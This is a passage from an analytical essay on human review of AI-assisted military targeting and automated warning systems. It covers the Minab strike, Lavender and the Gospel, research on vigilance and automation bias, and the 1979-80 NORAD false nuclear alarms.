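In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran went further, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, written for the campaigning site Antiwar.com, adds that the mission thought the attackers had aimed at the school building and rejected the idea that a strike on a neighbouring site had gone astray. The attackers could have aimed at the building because they wrongly believed it was military. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026)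 reports that the investigators considered the American forces reckless, which fits such a mistake better than a wish to kill children.

By 11 March a Pentagon inquiry had attributed the deaths to an American "targeting error" (Turse 2026, *Pentagon Report*). According to Klare, a preliminary assessment by US Central Command, which ran the campaign, found that American intelligence maps did not show that the site had long ago become a school. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed "human error in wartime". Central Command declined to tell The Philadelphia Inquirer whether AI had played a part. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, but by late September the military had still not formally accepted responsibility, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by The Yeshiva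 World (*TARGETING OVERHAUL*, 2026).

heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* describes the most likely sequence of events, in which a database still listed the school as military, Maven took over the entry, and nobody verified it. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In the same article, the retired general David Petraeus says he believes that AI helped with the targeting and a human made the final decision. This is an informed guess, since he is outside the chain of command. Klare's account says the site entered an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision, but it also calls AI's role unclear. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October.

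There is strong evidence that the record was out of date, but the evidence for Maven's recommendation comes from press reports, and it is not known how long any reviewer spent on the school. It may also be a mistake to choose between "human error" and "AI error", since a person who failed to update a database, software that repeated the entry and an officer who approved it could all have contributed to the same strike.

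Reviewers need enough time to consult a source that could contradict the recommendation. More time alone would not necessarily have saved the school at Minab, because a reviewer who spent two hours rereading the same database would have found the same wrong entry. Five minutes with a recent image of the playground might have been enough. Reviewers also need to know how long ago anyone last checked what the building was. At Minab, it had been years.

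Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir seem to have drawn a similar lesson. The Yeshiva World describes dozens of changes since the strike. The software now flags inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence and helps analysts work out whether a building is civilian. Staff use more public information and have stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets. But Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases, so an analyst who spots an error must get someone else to fix it before another headquarters relies on the same entry.

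Congress took up the question of speed on 16 September 2026, the day before the press reported the UN findings. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, heard five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the commission asked them to consider, among other things, the erosion of meaningful human control. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their warning that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control. The workload calculation gives this warning limited support, since it shows that approval can remain compulsory while the time for it shrinks to almost nothing. Only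 the military has the review times needed to tell whether that happened in Iran.

### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call, two Israeli–Palestinian news outlets, on Lavender, a system the Israeli military had used in Gaza. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the software rated people by how likely they were to belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target and called the human contribution "a stamp of approval". According to the report, the main check was confirming that the target was a man.

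At 20 seconds each, one person could go through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 17 shifts of 12 hours. At 14.4 minutes each, the same work would take 740 shifts. The shorter check leaves no chance to catch most mistakes. The sources said that a manual check of a sample had found Lavender right about 90% of the time. It had mistakenly identified police officers, relatives of militants and people who had acquired a militant's old phone as targets, and checking the target's sex catches such an error only when the person is a woman.

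The Israeli military rejects this account. It said that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people forces may attack. It also said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and in the military's own orders.

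Part of this dispute is about what Lavender is, and a database that scores or sorts people could fit either description. On time, the military described what its rules require, while the officers described what they say they did. Both accounts could be true if officers under pressure ignored the rules. The officers' anonymity makes their account hard to test, and the 20 seconds one person described may not have been typical, or the only check before a strike. Logs showing when each analyst opened and approved a file would resolve much of the disagreement about time.

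The Gospel, a different Israeli system, recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and the military has been proud of its pace. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, said in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine had produced 100 in a day. The military says that the Gospel gives recommendations to human analysts, and that the aim is for the recommendation to match the analyst's own identification completely. This aim is sound if the analyst identifies the target before seeing the recommendation, but an analyst who sees the recommendation first can produce a complete match by agreeing with it.

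### What the saved time is for

Armed forces want speed for good reasons. Cooper said in March that AI tools let American leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". A mobile launcher may drive away minutes after firing, and a side that needs an hour to approve the strike will hit an empty field and may then be fired on again. Klare reports that American officers valued Maven's pace because it kept Iran from rebuilding what it had lost. Even ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which calls for urgent attention to autonomous targeting, accepts that there is a serious case for AI that shortens decision cycles. Rosen and Anderson-Samways say in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the advantage could be decisive against a strong opponent.

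Faster analysis can also help civilians. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of the company's imagery. Unwatched footage may show children arriving at a building as well as launchers leaving it. If software does the counting and searching, people can concentrate on the doubtful cases.

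There is little evidence that commanders use the time they save to deliberate longer. In the American exercises, the assessors were impressed that the staff could be a hundredth of the size. In Iran and Gaza, officials stressed the number of targets. Both facts show that commanders have other uses for the time, though neither proves that checks got worse, since better tools can make a short check a good one.

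A 2019 raid in Syria shows another way decision-makers can run out of time. As American special forces attacked the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven's computer vision picked out a nearby vehicle that people had missed. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the ground commander then called in an attack. Two of the occupants died and a third, who said they were farm labourers driving home, lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. Without the software, the crew would not have had to judge the vehicle in the middle of a raid, when they were least able to investigate.

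Shabibi also looked at Somalia, where American forces introduced Maven in December 2017. She found that civilian harm had increased and saw no evidence that the software had reduced it. This counts against confident promises that such software will make war less harmful to civilians, but it doesn't establish that Maven caused the increase, because the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017 and the military keeps secret which strikes Maven assisted. The strongest evidence that saved time can be used for checking is the set of changes made after Minab, but it is too early to know how well they work.

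The argument from speed is most persuasive when the enemy sets the deadline, as with an incoming missile or a launcher about to move. It is much weaker for a building that has stood in the same place for years. An attacker gains an advantage by hitting 1,000 such buildings on the first day, before the other side can disperse its forces and hide its equipment. This requires the strikes to be simultaneous, but reviewers can do most of the checking in the preceding weeks and look once more for changes before launch.

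Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to require careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage of targeting, but they do not calculate how much reviewer time this would take. If there are four stages and each review takes ten minutes, the 20 reviewers in the illustration can handle 360 targets a day. Unless the Pentagon hired more reviewers or struck fewer targets, the reviews would be very quick.

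The same illustration can show when software leaves time for hard cases. Suppose the software lets reviewers clear a routine target properly in five minutes, and one target in 20 is hard.

| Targets a day | Time for routine targets | Time left for each hard target |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,750 minutes | 193 minutes |
| 2,000 | 9,500 minutes | 49 minutes |
| 3,000 | 14,250 minutes | 1 minute |

With the same software and staff, a reviewer with doubts about a building has over three hours to find recent images and phone someone who knows the town when there are 1,000 targets a day, but only one minute when there are 3,000.

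## Why people watching automated systems miss errors

Having enough time to judge a track helps only if the supervisor notices that it needs judging. Suppose track 0417 appears at three in the morning, in the fourth hour of a watch, and the battery's software has labelled every aircraft correctly for weeks. The supervisor may still let the battery fire at an airliner, despite having several minutes, a working halt key and a line on the display giving the reason for the label.

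Psychologists have studied lapses in monitoring since the Second World War. A person watching a machine may stop looking, lose the skill to take over, misunderstand what it is doing, see what they expect instead of what is there, or leave the checking to the machine. These failures have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with the others.

### Loss of vigilance

In 1943 British air force commanders wanted to know why their radar operators were missing German submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job to find out (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). Observers watched a pointer move round a plain white background in regular steps and had to report the occasional double step. Their detection rate fell steeply in the first 30 minutes of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that.

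Klein and Feltmate (2025) write in *The vigilance decrement* that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline in observers' vigilance. Urging the observers to be especially attentive had no effect, so a commander's telling the crew to stay alert after a missed track may not help.

Researchers still disagree about why detection falls. Many use signal detection theory, which separates a watcher's ability to tell signals from background from their readiness to report one. The measure of ability, called d′, compares two proportions:

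d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of real signals the watcher reports, F is the share of harmless events they report as signals, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. In these invented figures, the watcher ends up missing half the real signals in two different ways.

| Point in the watch | Real signals reported | Harmless events reported | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 84% | 16% | 2 |
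| Later, if the watcher has become more cautious | 50% | 2.3% | 2 |
| Later, if the watcher has become less able to tell them apart | 50% | 16% | 1 |

Two experiments published in 1963 reached different conclusions about why watchers miss signals. One found that they became more cautious about reporting signals, and the other that they became less able to detect them. Klein and Feltmate suggest that watchers may also stop paying attention for a while. Someone who is daydreaming reports neither real signals nor harmless events, which can look like caution and reduced ability combined. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, recent studies point most consistently to caution and lapses of attention.

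An inspector who counts only missed tracks cannot tell whether an operator has become too cautious about reporting or has stopped paying attention. A cautious operator may need to hear that the commander would rather have a doubtful report than none, while a distracted one needs a break.

### Loss of skill and of the thread of events

Alarms can alert a tired crew to things they might miss, but automation also creates problems. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must then take over when something unusual happens, after months of watching the machine do the routine work that used to keep their skills fresh.

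A crew that labelled tracks by hand every day would probably have seen many airliners leave the corridor to avoid storms, while a crew that has only watched the software may never have had to work out what such an aircraft was doing. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) suggests that pilots who regularly switch off the computer to practise are also likely to monitor it better. This is plausible, but the article gives no measurements to support it.

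Even skilled operators can lose track of what is happening. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions with an expert system, which then failed. Those who had relied on more automation understood the situation less well and took longer to decide without it, though they had perceived the basic facts about as well as the others. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had shifted from working out answers themselves to passively receiving them.

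This weakens a common safeguard, letting the supervisor switch to manual control when in doubt. Switching gives the supervisor of 0417 authority over the shot, but they have only the remaining minutes to gain the understanding they would have built up by following the aircraft from the start.

### Confusion about the mode

An alert, skilled person can still do the wrong thing if the machine is in a different mode than they think. In January 1992 an Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. A leading explanation is that the crew entered "33" to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, while the autopilot was in a mode that treated the same digits as 3,300 feet a minute, a far steeper descent.

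The American officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to "ready" in 2003 made a similar mistake. In the 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied airline cockpits and found that pilots were especially likely to lose track of the automation's mode when it changed without a direct command. Asking people to be more vigilant would do little to help, because someone who feels sure of the mode has no reason to check it.

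### Expectation

People also detect more of what they expect. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment from the 1960s in which observers saw a row of six discs every two seconds and reported any row where one disc was slightly larger. The researchers varied the share of rows with a larger disc from 2% to 36%. As the share rose, the observers reported more of those rows but also made more false reports.

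Operators are right to take a doubtful signal more seriously when genuine signals are common, because it is then more likely to be genuine. An air-defence crew will therefore see the same ambiguous aircraft as more hostile in the week after an attack than in a quiet year. The danger is that expecting an attack can also lead the crew to perceive evidence that isn't there.

In simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the cockpit's alerting system gave airline pilots a false warning of an engine fire. Before the flights, researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire. According to Aviation Today, virtually all of them shut down the engine anyway, then wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied pilots who flew computerised cockpits and found that they tended to "remember" expected cues that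 had not been there.

Crew members interviewed after a shooting may sincerely describe checks that nobody made or signs that never appeared, so a recording of what the screen showed is better evidence than their accounts.

### Automation bias

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran the classic experiment on people who rely on a machine instead of checking for themselves. Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights, keeping a symbol on a moving target and pressing buttons when they passed a point on the map or when a gauge entered its red zone. Half also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

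The automated aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 of the same six for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the screen.

Yet people with the aid did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7 for those without it. They gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. The aid would therefore do more harm than good if a mistake on one of those 12 events were more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a mistake on one of the other 88. Shooting down an airliner is far worse than missing a waypoint, but air-defence software also prevents grave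 mistakes, such as missed missiles. Any case for or against such software has to count both the grave mistakes it causes and those it prevents.

The students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so too much faith in its reliability does not explain these results. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. They seem to have treated the aid as a colleague handling that part of the job.

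Skitka's next experiment tested some remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second person made no difference to either kind of error, and neither did showing the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Telling students they must verify every instruction did not help significantly either. Students taught about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions, on average 2.59 out of six compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but missed just as many unannounced events.

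The result for pairs is a reason to doubt that a second signature amounts to a second check, but it comes from students, and the second student also had multiplication problems to work through. The study of professional pilots by Mosier and colleagues was slightly more hopeful. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect, but those who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors. This may only mean that conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check.

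### Black Box Warfare

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI decision-support system for targeting. The abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. This finding challenges the assumption, often made by legal and ethical writers, that soldiers will rubber-stamp whatever a targeting system recommends.

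According to Shereshevsky (2026), participants in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. More detailed information eliminated the gap, although the abstract says only that explanations reduce aversion. Shereshevsky adds that the researchers found no evidence of automation bias, and that this is one study with clear limits.

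It is the most realistic experiment of its kind, and it is strong evidence against the idea that soldiers always defer to machines. But officers can prefer human advice and still accept too much machine advice. If they approved 90% of the strikes that people recommended and 80% of those that software recommended, they would clearly prefer human advice but still approve most of the software's recommendations. Whether 80% was too many would depend on how many of the software's targets were valid.

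The explanations made participants more willing to rely on the software, which is an improvement only if the software is right. At Minab, a detailed explanation based on the outdated database would have made the school look like a better-documented military target.

### Aircraft identification in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants identified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer.

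People switched their answer to match the advice in 23% of the rounds with advice. If the advice contradicted their first answer in half of those rounds, as an even random split would produce, they switched in nearly half of the disagreements.

People were more or less willing to change an answer after AI advice depending on how much they knew about AI. The predicted rate of changing an answer was 20% for those with the least knowledge, familiarity and experience, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a shift from aversion to overconfidence, and then to balanced judgement. On this view, people with a little knowledge trust AI because they have not yet learned its limits.

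The curve alone cannot establish that, because it counts good and bad changes together. Experts who changed fewer answers might have been rejecting good advice. Further evidence supports Horowitz and Kahn's reading for people who had done badly in practice. In that group, the share who used the AI's advice correctly rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased.

### West Point cadets

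In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier rounds, where people could check the aircraft's features against a guide, cadets followed the AI's wrong advice less than half as often as the comparison group. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the predicted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

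Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the source had been extensively tested as when they heard that it was still in training. The young civilians changed theirs almost as often in either case. This is good evidence that the cadets were more discerning, but much weaker evidence that military education was the reason, because the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, the civilians came from nine countries, and the civilian survey took place three years earlier.

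The paper also reports that both groups showed algorithm aversion about 45% of the time, which seems far too high. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in 44% of rounds, there would be about 519 easy rounds with advice, and the percentage is based on 516. It therefore appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right, where keeping the same answer does not mean rejecting the AI's advice.

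### Random advice on simulated strikes

The strongest evidence of overtrust comes from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw a series of eight images, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol and shown for 650 milliseconds. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

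The robot's advice was random. When it disagreed with people, they reversed their answer in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67.3% in the second (423 participants). Their accuracy when the robot disagreed fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. Making the robot more human-like had little effect.

Participants had some reason to defer. They were unsure of their own memory, believed the robot was better at the task, and never learned who had been right. But the robot had told them it could make mistakes, and it disagreed with them in about half of the 12 trials. A person who is right 72% of the time should expect a perfect adviser to disagree in only three or four. Few people would notice that difference without keeping count, and a crew that never learns whether its past labels were right would have the same difficulty.

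### Why the results differ

The percentages from these experiments measure different things.

| Study | Participants | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Approval of strikes on human or machine advice | Readier to approve on human advice |
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | Any change of answer after AI advice | 16% to 25%, depending on AI background |
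| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 young civilians | Change to a wrong answer after wrong AI advice | 8.3% of cadets, 18.2% of civilians |
| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 students and others at a university, 423 people online | Reversal when a random adviser disagreed | 58.3% and 67.3% |

Differences in what people could check probably explain much of the contrast. In the easier aircraft rounds they could see the evidence, but in the drone task the symbol had vanished and they had to rely on memory. People who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had started with an average confidence of about 66 out of 100, compared with about 49 for those who gave way. A supervisor who sees only the word "hostile" is in a situation closer to the drone task than to the aircraft rounds.

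High stakes seem to make people more cautious about machines, but not reliably. The Israeli personnel distrusted software most when many civilians might die, whereas Holbrook's participants followed a robot's random advice despite the warning about children. The direction of the advice may matter, since participants in the drone task were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian". Their reluctance to kill gave them some protection against bad advice, but it would not help if the software wrongly said that a building was empty.

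Experience can help or hinder people who work with automated systems, because confidence in their own skill protects them against bad advice but also gets in the way of good advice. The cadets resisted wrong advice better than civilians did. National Intelligence University (2023) found that experienced professionals were more accurate with AI aids that explained more, yet people who rated themselves experts engaged only reluctantly with sophisticated algorithms. A US Army article on research at the Army's own laboratory is headlined *Most people overlook artificial intelligence despite flawless advice*.

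The effect of time pressure is harder to isolate. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people relied more on advice in the harder rounds, but those rounds also showed less of the aircraft and always came last. Holbrook's participants could look at the final image for as long as they liked and still deferred in most disagreements. Extra time helped them little because it gave them no new evidence.

### From the experiment to the watch

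The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the survey. In Mackworth's test, detection declined most steeply over the first half-hour, and a real watch can last for hours. None of the four studies of target advice tested people exhausted by weeks of night shifts.

No one was in danger, either. Fear might make an air-defence crew accept a "hostile" label more readily, because the aircraft could be about to kill them. It might also make soldiers want a human in charge. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* cites a 2017 finding that American troops preferred crewed aircraft to drones when forces on the ground were under fire, though drone operators disputed it.

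Bad advice was also unusually common in the experiments. In the aircraft and drone tasks, the advice was about as likely to be wrong as right. A fielded system may be right hundreds of times in a row, and a research review cited by Kahn and colleagues found more automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate. The experiments may therefore underestimate how readily an experienced crew would accept a rare error. They also did not test how people respond when a system fails to alert them, because participants always either received a recommendation or had no chance to revise their answer.

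Even officers who distrust a system may approve more targets if it recommends far more of them. If software produced 50 targets a day, as in Shereshevsky's example, officers who rejected half would still approve more than 9,000 a year.

The participants also answered as individuals, with no commander waiting for their decision. In a headquarters, an officer may have to justify the delay caused by rejecting a recommendation but may never have to explain approving one. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures can tell staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, which would be a failure of the organisation rather than a bias in the operator. They suspect something similar happened with Lavender in Gaza. They think the early reports that officers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen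 to accept. If so, an officer who trusted the software neither too much nor too little could have followed the rules and still approved the wrong people.

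## Checking a warning of nuclear attack

An officer in a nuclear warning centre may trust the sensors exactly as much as their record justifies and still badly misjudge a warning, because the chance that a warning is real also depends on how often real attacks occur, known as the base rate. No country with a missile-warning system has ever come under nuclear missile attack, so any base rate has to be a guess.

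### How often a warning would be true

The following figures are assumptions, chosen only to show how the calculation works. The chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, the sensors detect 99% of attacks, and they also produce one false alarm a year. In 100,000 such years there would be 100 attacks, of which the sensors would report 99, and 100,000 false alarms. Only 99 of the 100,099 warnings would be true, or about 0.1%:

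(0.001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.001 × 0.99 + 1) ≈ 0.001

These sensors miss only one attack in a hundred, but 999 in every 1,000 of their warnings would still be false.

A second, independent sensor that detects 95% of attacks and wrongly confirms one false alarm in 1,000 would confirm 94 of the 99 real warnings and 100 of the 100,000 false ones. A warning that both sensors support would therefore be true about 48% of the time. Nearly all of this improvement comes from rejecting false alarms.

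The second sensor rejects false alarms only if the two sensors fail for different reasons. If they share a fault, perhaps in a computer that handles data from both, the second might wrongly confirm one false alarm in ten. It would then confirm 10,000 false alarms along with the 94 real warnings, and the share of confirmed warnings that are real would drop to about 0.9%. The officer would see two sensors in agreement whether or not they shared a fault.

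A crisis changes the starting estimate of how likely an attack is. Suppose a government's intelligence staff put the chance of an attack in the coming week at 1%. The equipment is the same as before, so the chance of a false alarm that week is still about 2%.

| What the officer has seen | Chance of a real attack, ordinary year | Chance of a real attack, crisis week |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor reports an attack | 0.1% | 34% |
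| An independent sensor confirms it | 48% | 99.8% |
| A sensor with a shared fault confirms it | 0.9% | 83% |
| An independent sensor is working but detects nothing | 0.005% | 2.5% |

A leader who takes the warning more seriously in the crisis week is reasoning correctly, but the 1 in 100 is a guess about another government's intentions. If that government has no plan to attack, a wrong guess and a shared fault can together produce 83% confidence in an attack that is not coming. Even the most reassuring result, in which the second sensor detects nothing, leaves a 1 in 40 chance of attack, which few leaders would find easy to ignore.

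Each side may also react to the other's precautions. After the American false alarms of 1980, reporters asked whether Soviet officers who saw the United States raise its alert might raise theirs, starting a chain reaction. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records, a US defence official would not rule this out.

### Two kinds of sensor and thirty minutes

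The American warning system relies on satellites that detect the heat of a burning rocket motor and ground radars that detect the missile itself. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), calls this "dual phenomenology" and describes it as a critical design feature. Something that causes a false alarm in one kind of sensor will usually not cause one in the other. In 1960, a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack, but a satellite's heat sensor would not register the moon as a rocket motor. Sunlight on a cloud can register as one, but a missile-warning radar would show nothing there.

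Confirmation takes time because a radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. An intercontinental missile needs about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. According to the National Security Archive, American satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes' warning and the northern radars about 15. The radars of the 1960s gave three to seven minutes' warning of missiles launched from submarines off the coast.

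These times matter most to a government that plans to launch on warning, which means firing its nuclear weapons after sensors report an attack but before it arrives. A government might plan this because its missiles in fixed silos, and the people who would order their launch, might not survive the attack. Suppose satellites report an attack after one minute, and sending the order and launching the missiles takes ten. The president and advisers then have 19 minutes to decide. If they wait for radar confirmation 15 minutes before impact, they have five. If the attack comes from submarine missiles seven minutes away, those missiles would land before the launch was complete.

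A government prepared to wait until after the first explosions to retaliate does not face this deadline, but it needs weapons that will survive the attack and someone still alive with the authority to use them.

In the system that Hart and Goldwater describe, officers dealt with a doubtful signal through a series of telephone conferences. Duty officers held a missile display conference to examine the data. If the threat seemed possible, a threat assessment conference brought in senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started measures to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president.

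From January 1979 to June 1980, there were 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. Four threat assessment conferences followed, and nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference. The assumed rate of one false alarm a year is therefore too low for the early stages and too high for the last one. At the 1979 rate of 78 possible threats a year, only about one in 79,000 would be a real attack, so most of a warning centre's work is ruling out threats.

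### Test data at NORAD, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that warns of air and missile attack, showed a massive Soviet strike. According to National Security Archive material, the screens showed 1,400 missiles. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that the pattern was unmistakably an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. It looked real because a test scenario written to resemble such an attack had got into the live warning system.

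Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded the explanation that the defence secretary, Harold Brown, gave President Carter. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had noticed discrepancies that a real attack could not have produced. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars that should have detected them showed none and the satellites showed no launches, although both systems were working. The officers could make this comparison because some sensor data reached them without passing through NORAD's computers.

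Brown wrote that they had judged the alarm false in under six minutes. The Air Force's historical note *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes to declare its confidence that no strategic attack was under way. Either time was quick enough for missiles with a 30-minute flight but might have been too slow for missiles launched from submarines close to the coast.

In the meantime, ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not on board. Accounts differ on what the nuclear forces did. Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered any increase in their alert, but PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* says that missile crews received preliminary launch warnings and bomber crews manned their aircraft. Brown had the records, but he also had a reason to reassure the president.

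Luck played a part, because the satellites showed no real launches when the test data appeared. They would have shown some during a training exercise like the one on 15 March 1980, when the Soviet Union fired four submarine-launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands and the projected path of one seemed to reach the United States. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, thinks that such a coincidence, or serious tension with Moscow, might have led officers to launch bombers or worse.

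Brown also told Carter that a ban on connecting the test computer without notice had made a repeat impossible. Less than four months later, test data was mistaken for real data on two consecutive days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) attributes one event to a radar computer that processed a simulated target as real, and the other to a switch in the wrong position at a ground station in Australia. No forces reacted. Everyone involved in the second test had received 72 hours' notice. NORAD eventually moved its testing to a separate site for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO.

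### A faulty component, June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. The number soon jumped to 200. In less than two minutes, bomber crews had orders to go to their aircraft and start the engines.

The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's memorandum to Carter, reports that after six minutes the same display showed 2,020 missiles, supposedly from radar data. After 12 minutes the Pentagon's screen showed 200, and then 220 intercontinental missiles that had all apparently landed. NORAD's own screen showed nothing throughout. The Pentagon duty officer called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. As a side effect, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off.

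Hart and Goldwater report that every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, for three reasons:

- The sensors had detected no missiles.
- The numbers did not follow any sequence that a real attack would produce.
- Different command posts were seeing different attacks.

A faulty 46-cent chip in the equipment that prepared NORAD's messages caused the false warning. NORAD continuously sent the other posts a message to check that the lines worked. The message had the same format as a real attack report, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some zeros with twos. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its staff could not see the error when the other posts phoned.

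Fortunately, the chip failed erratically. If it had sent every post the same plausible number, two of the three clues would have disappeared, leaving the officers with only the silence of the sensors. That one clue would have been enough in an ordinary year, but in the illustration's crisis week it would have left the 2.5% chance.

Engineers were still investigating a six-second false display from 28 May when the fault returned on 3 June. They then added software to catch the error and ran the computers in the same configuration, hoping to reproduce it. The error recurred on 6 June, but the new software failed to stop the message, and the bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD later made better changes, giving the line-check message a different format and installing a screen that showed what it transmitted. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a military talking paper, records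 a new rule that Strategic Air Command would not raise its readiness until NORAD expressed confidence in its system or data arrived directly from the sensors.

Officials disagreed about the danger. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way been close to unleashing nuclear war, but GAO wrote that false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". Both could be right, because starting bomber engines is far short of firing missiles, but another government might still notice it.

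The senators also worried that the officers might not have recognised a real attack if it had begun with a few minutes of nonsensical data. After the officers had identified the data as false, there was "an air of confusion" while they looked for the source. Brown told Carter that repeated false alarms must not lead people to ignore a real one. A crew that learns to dismiss warnings may miss a real attack, so an inspector should test for that mistake too.

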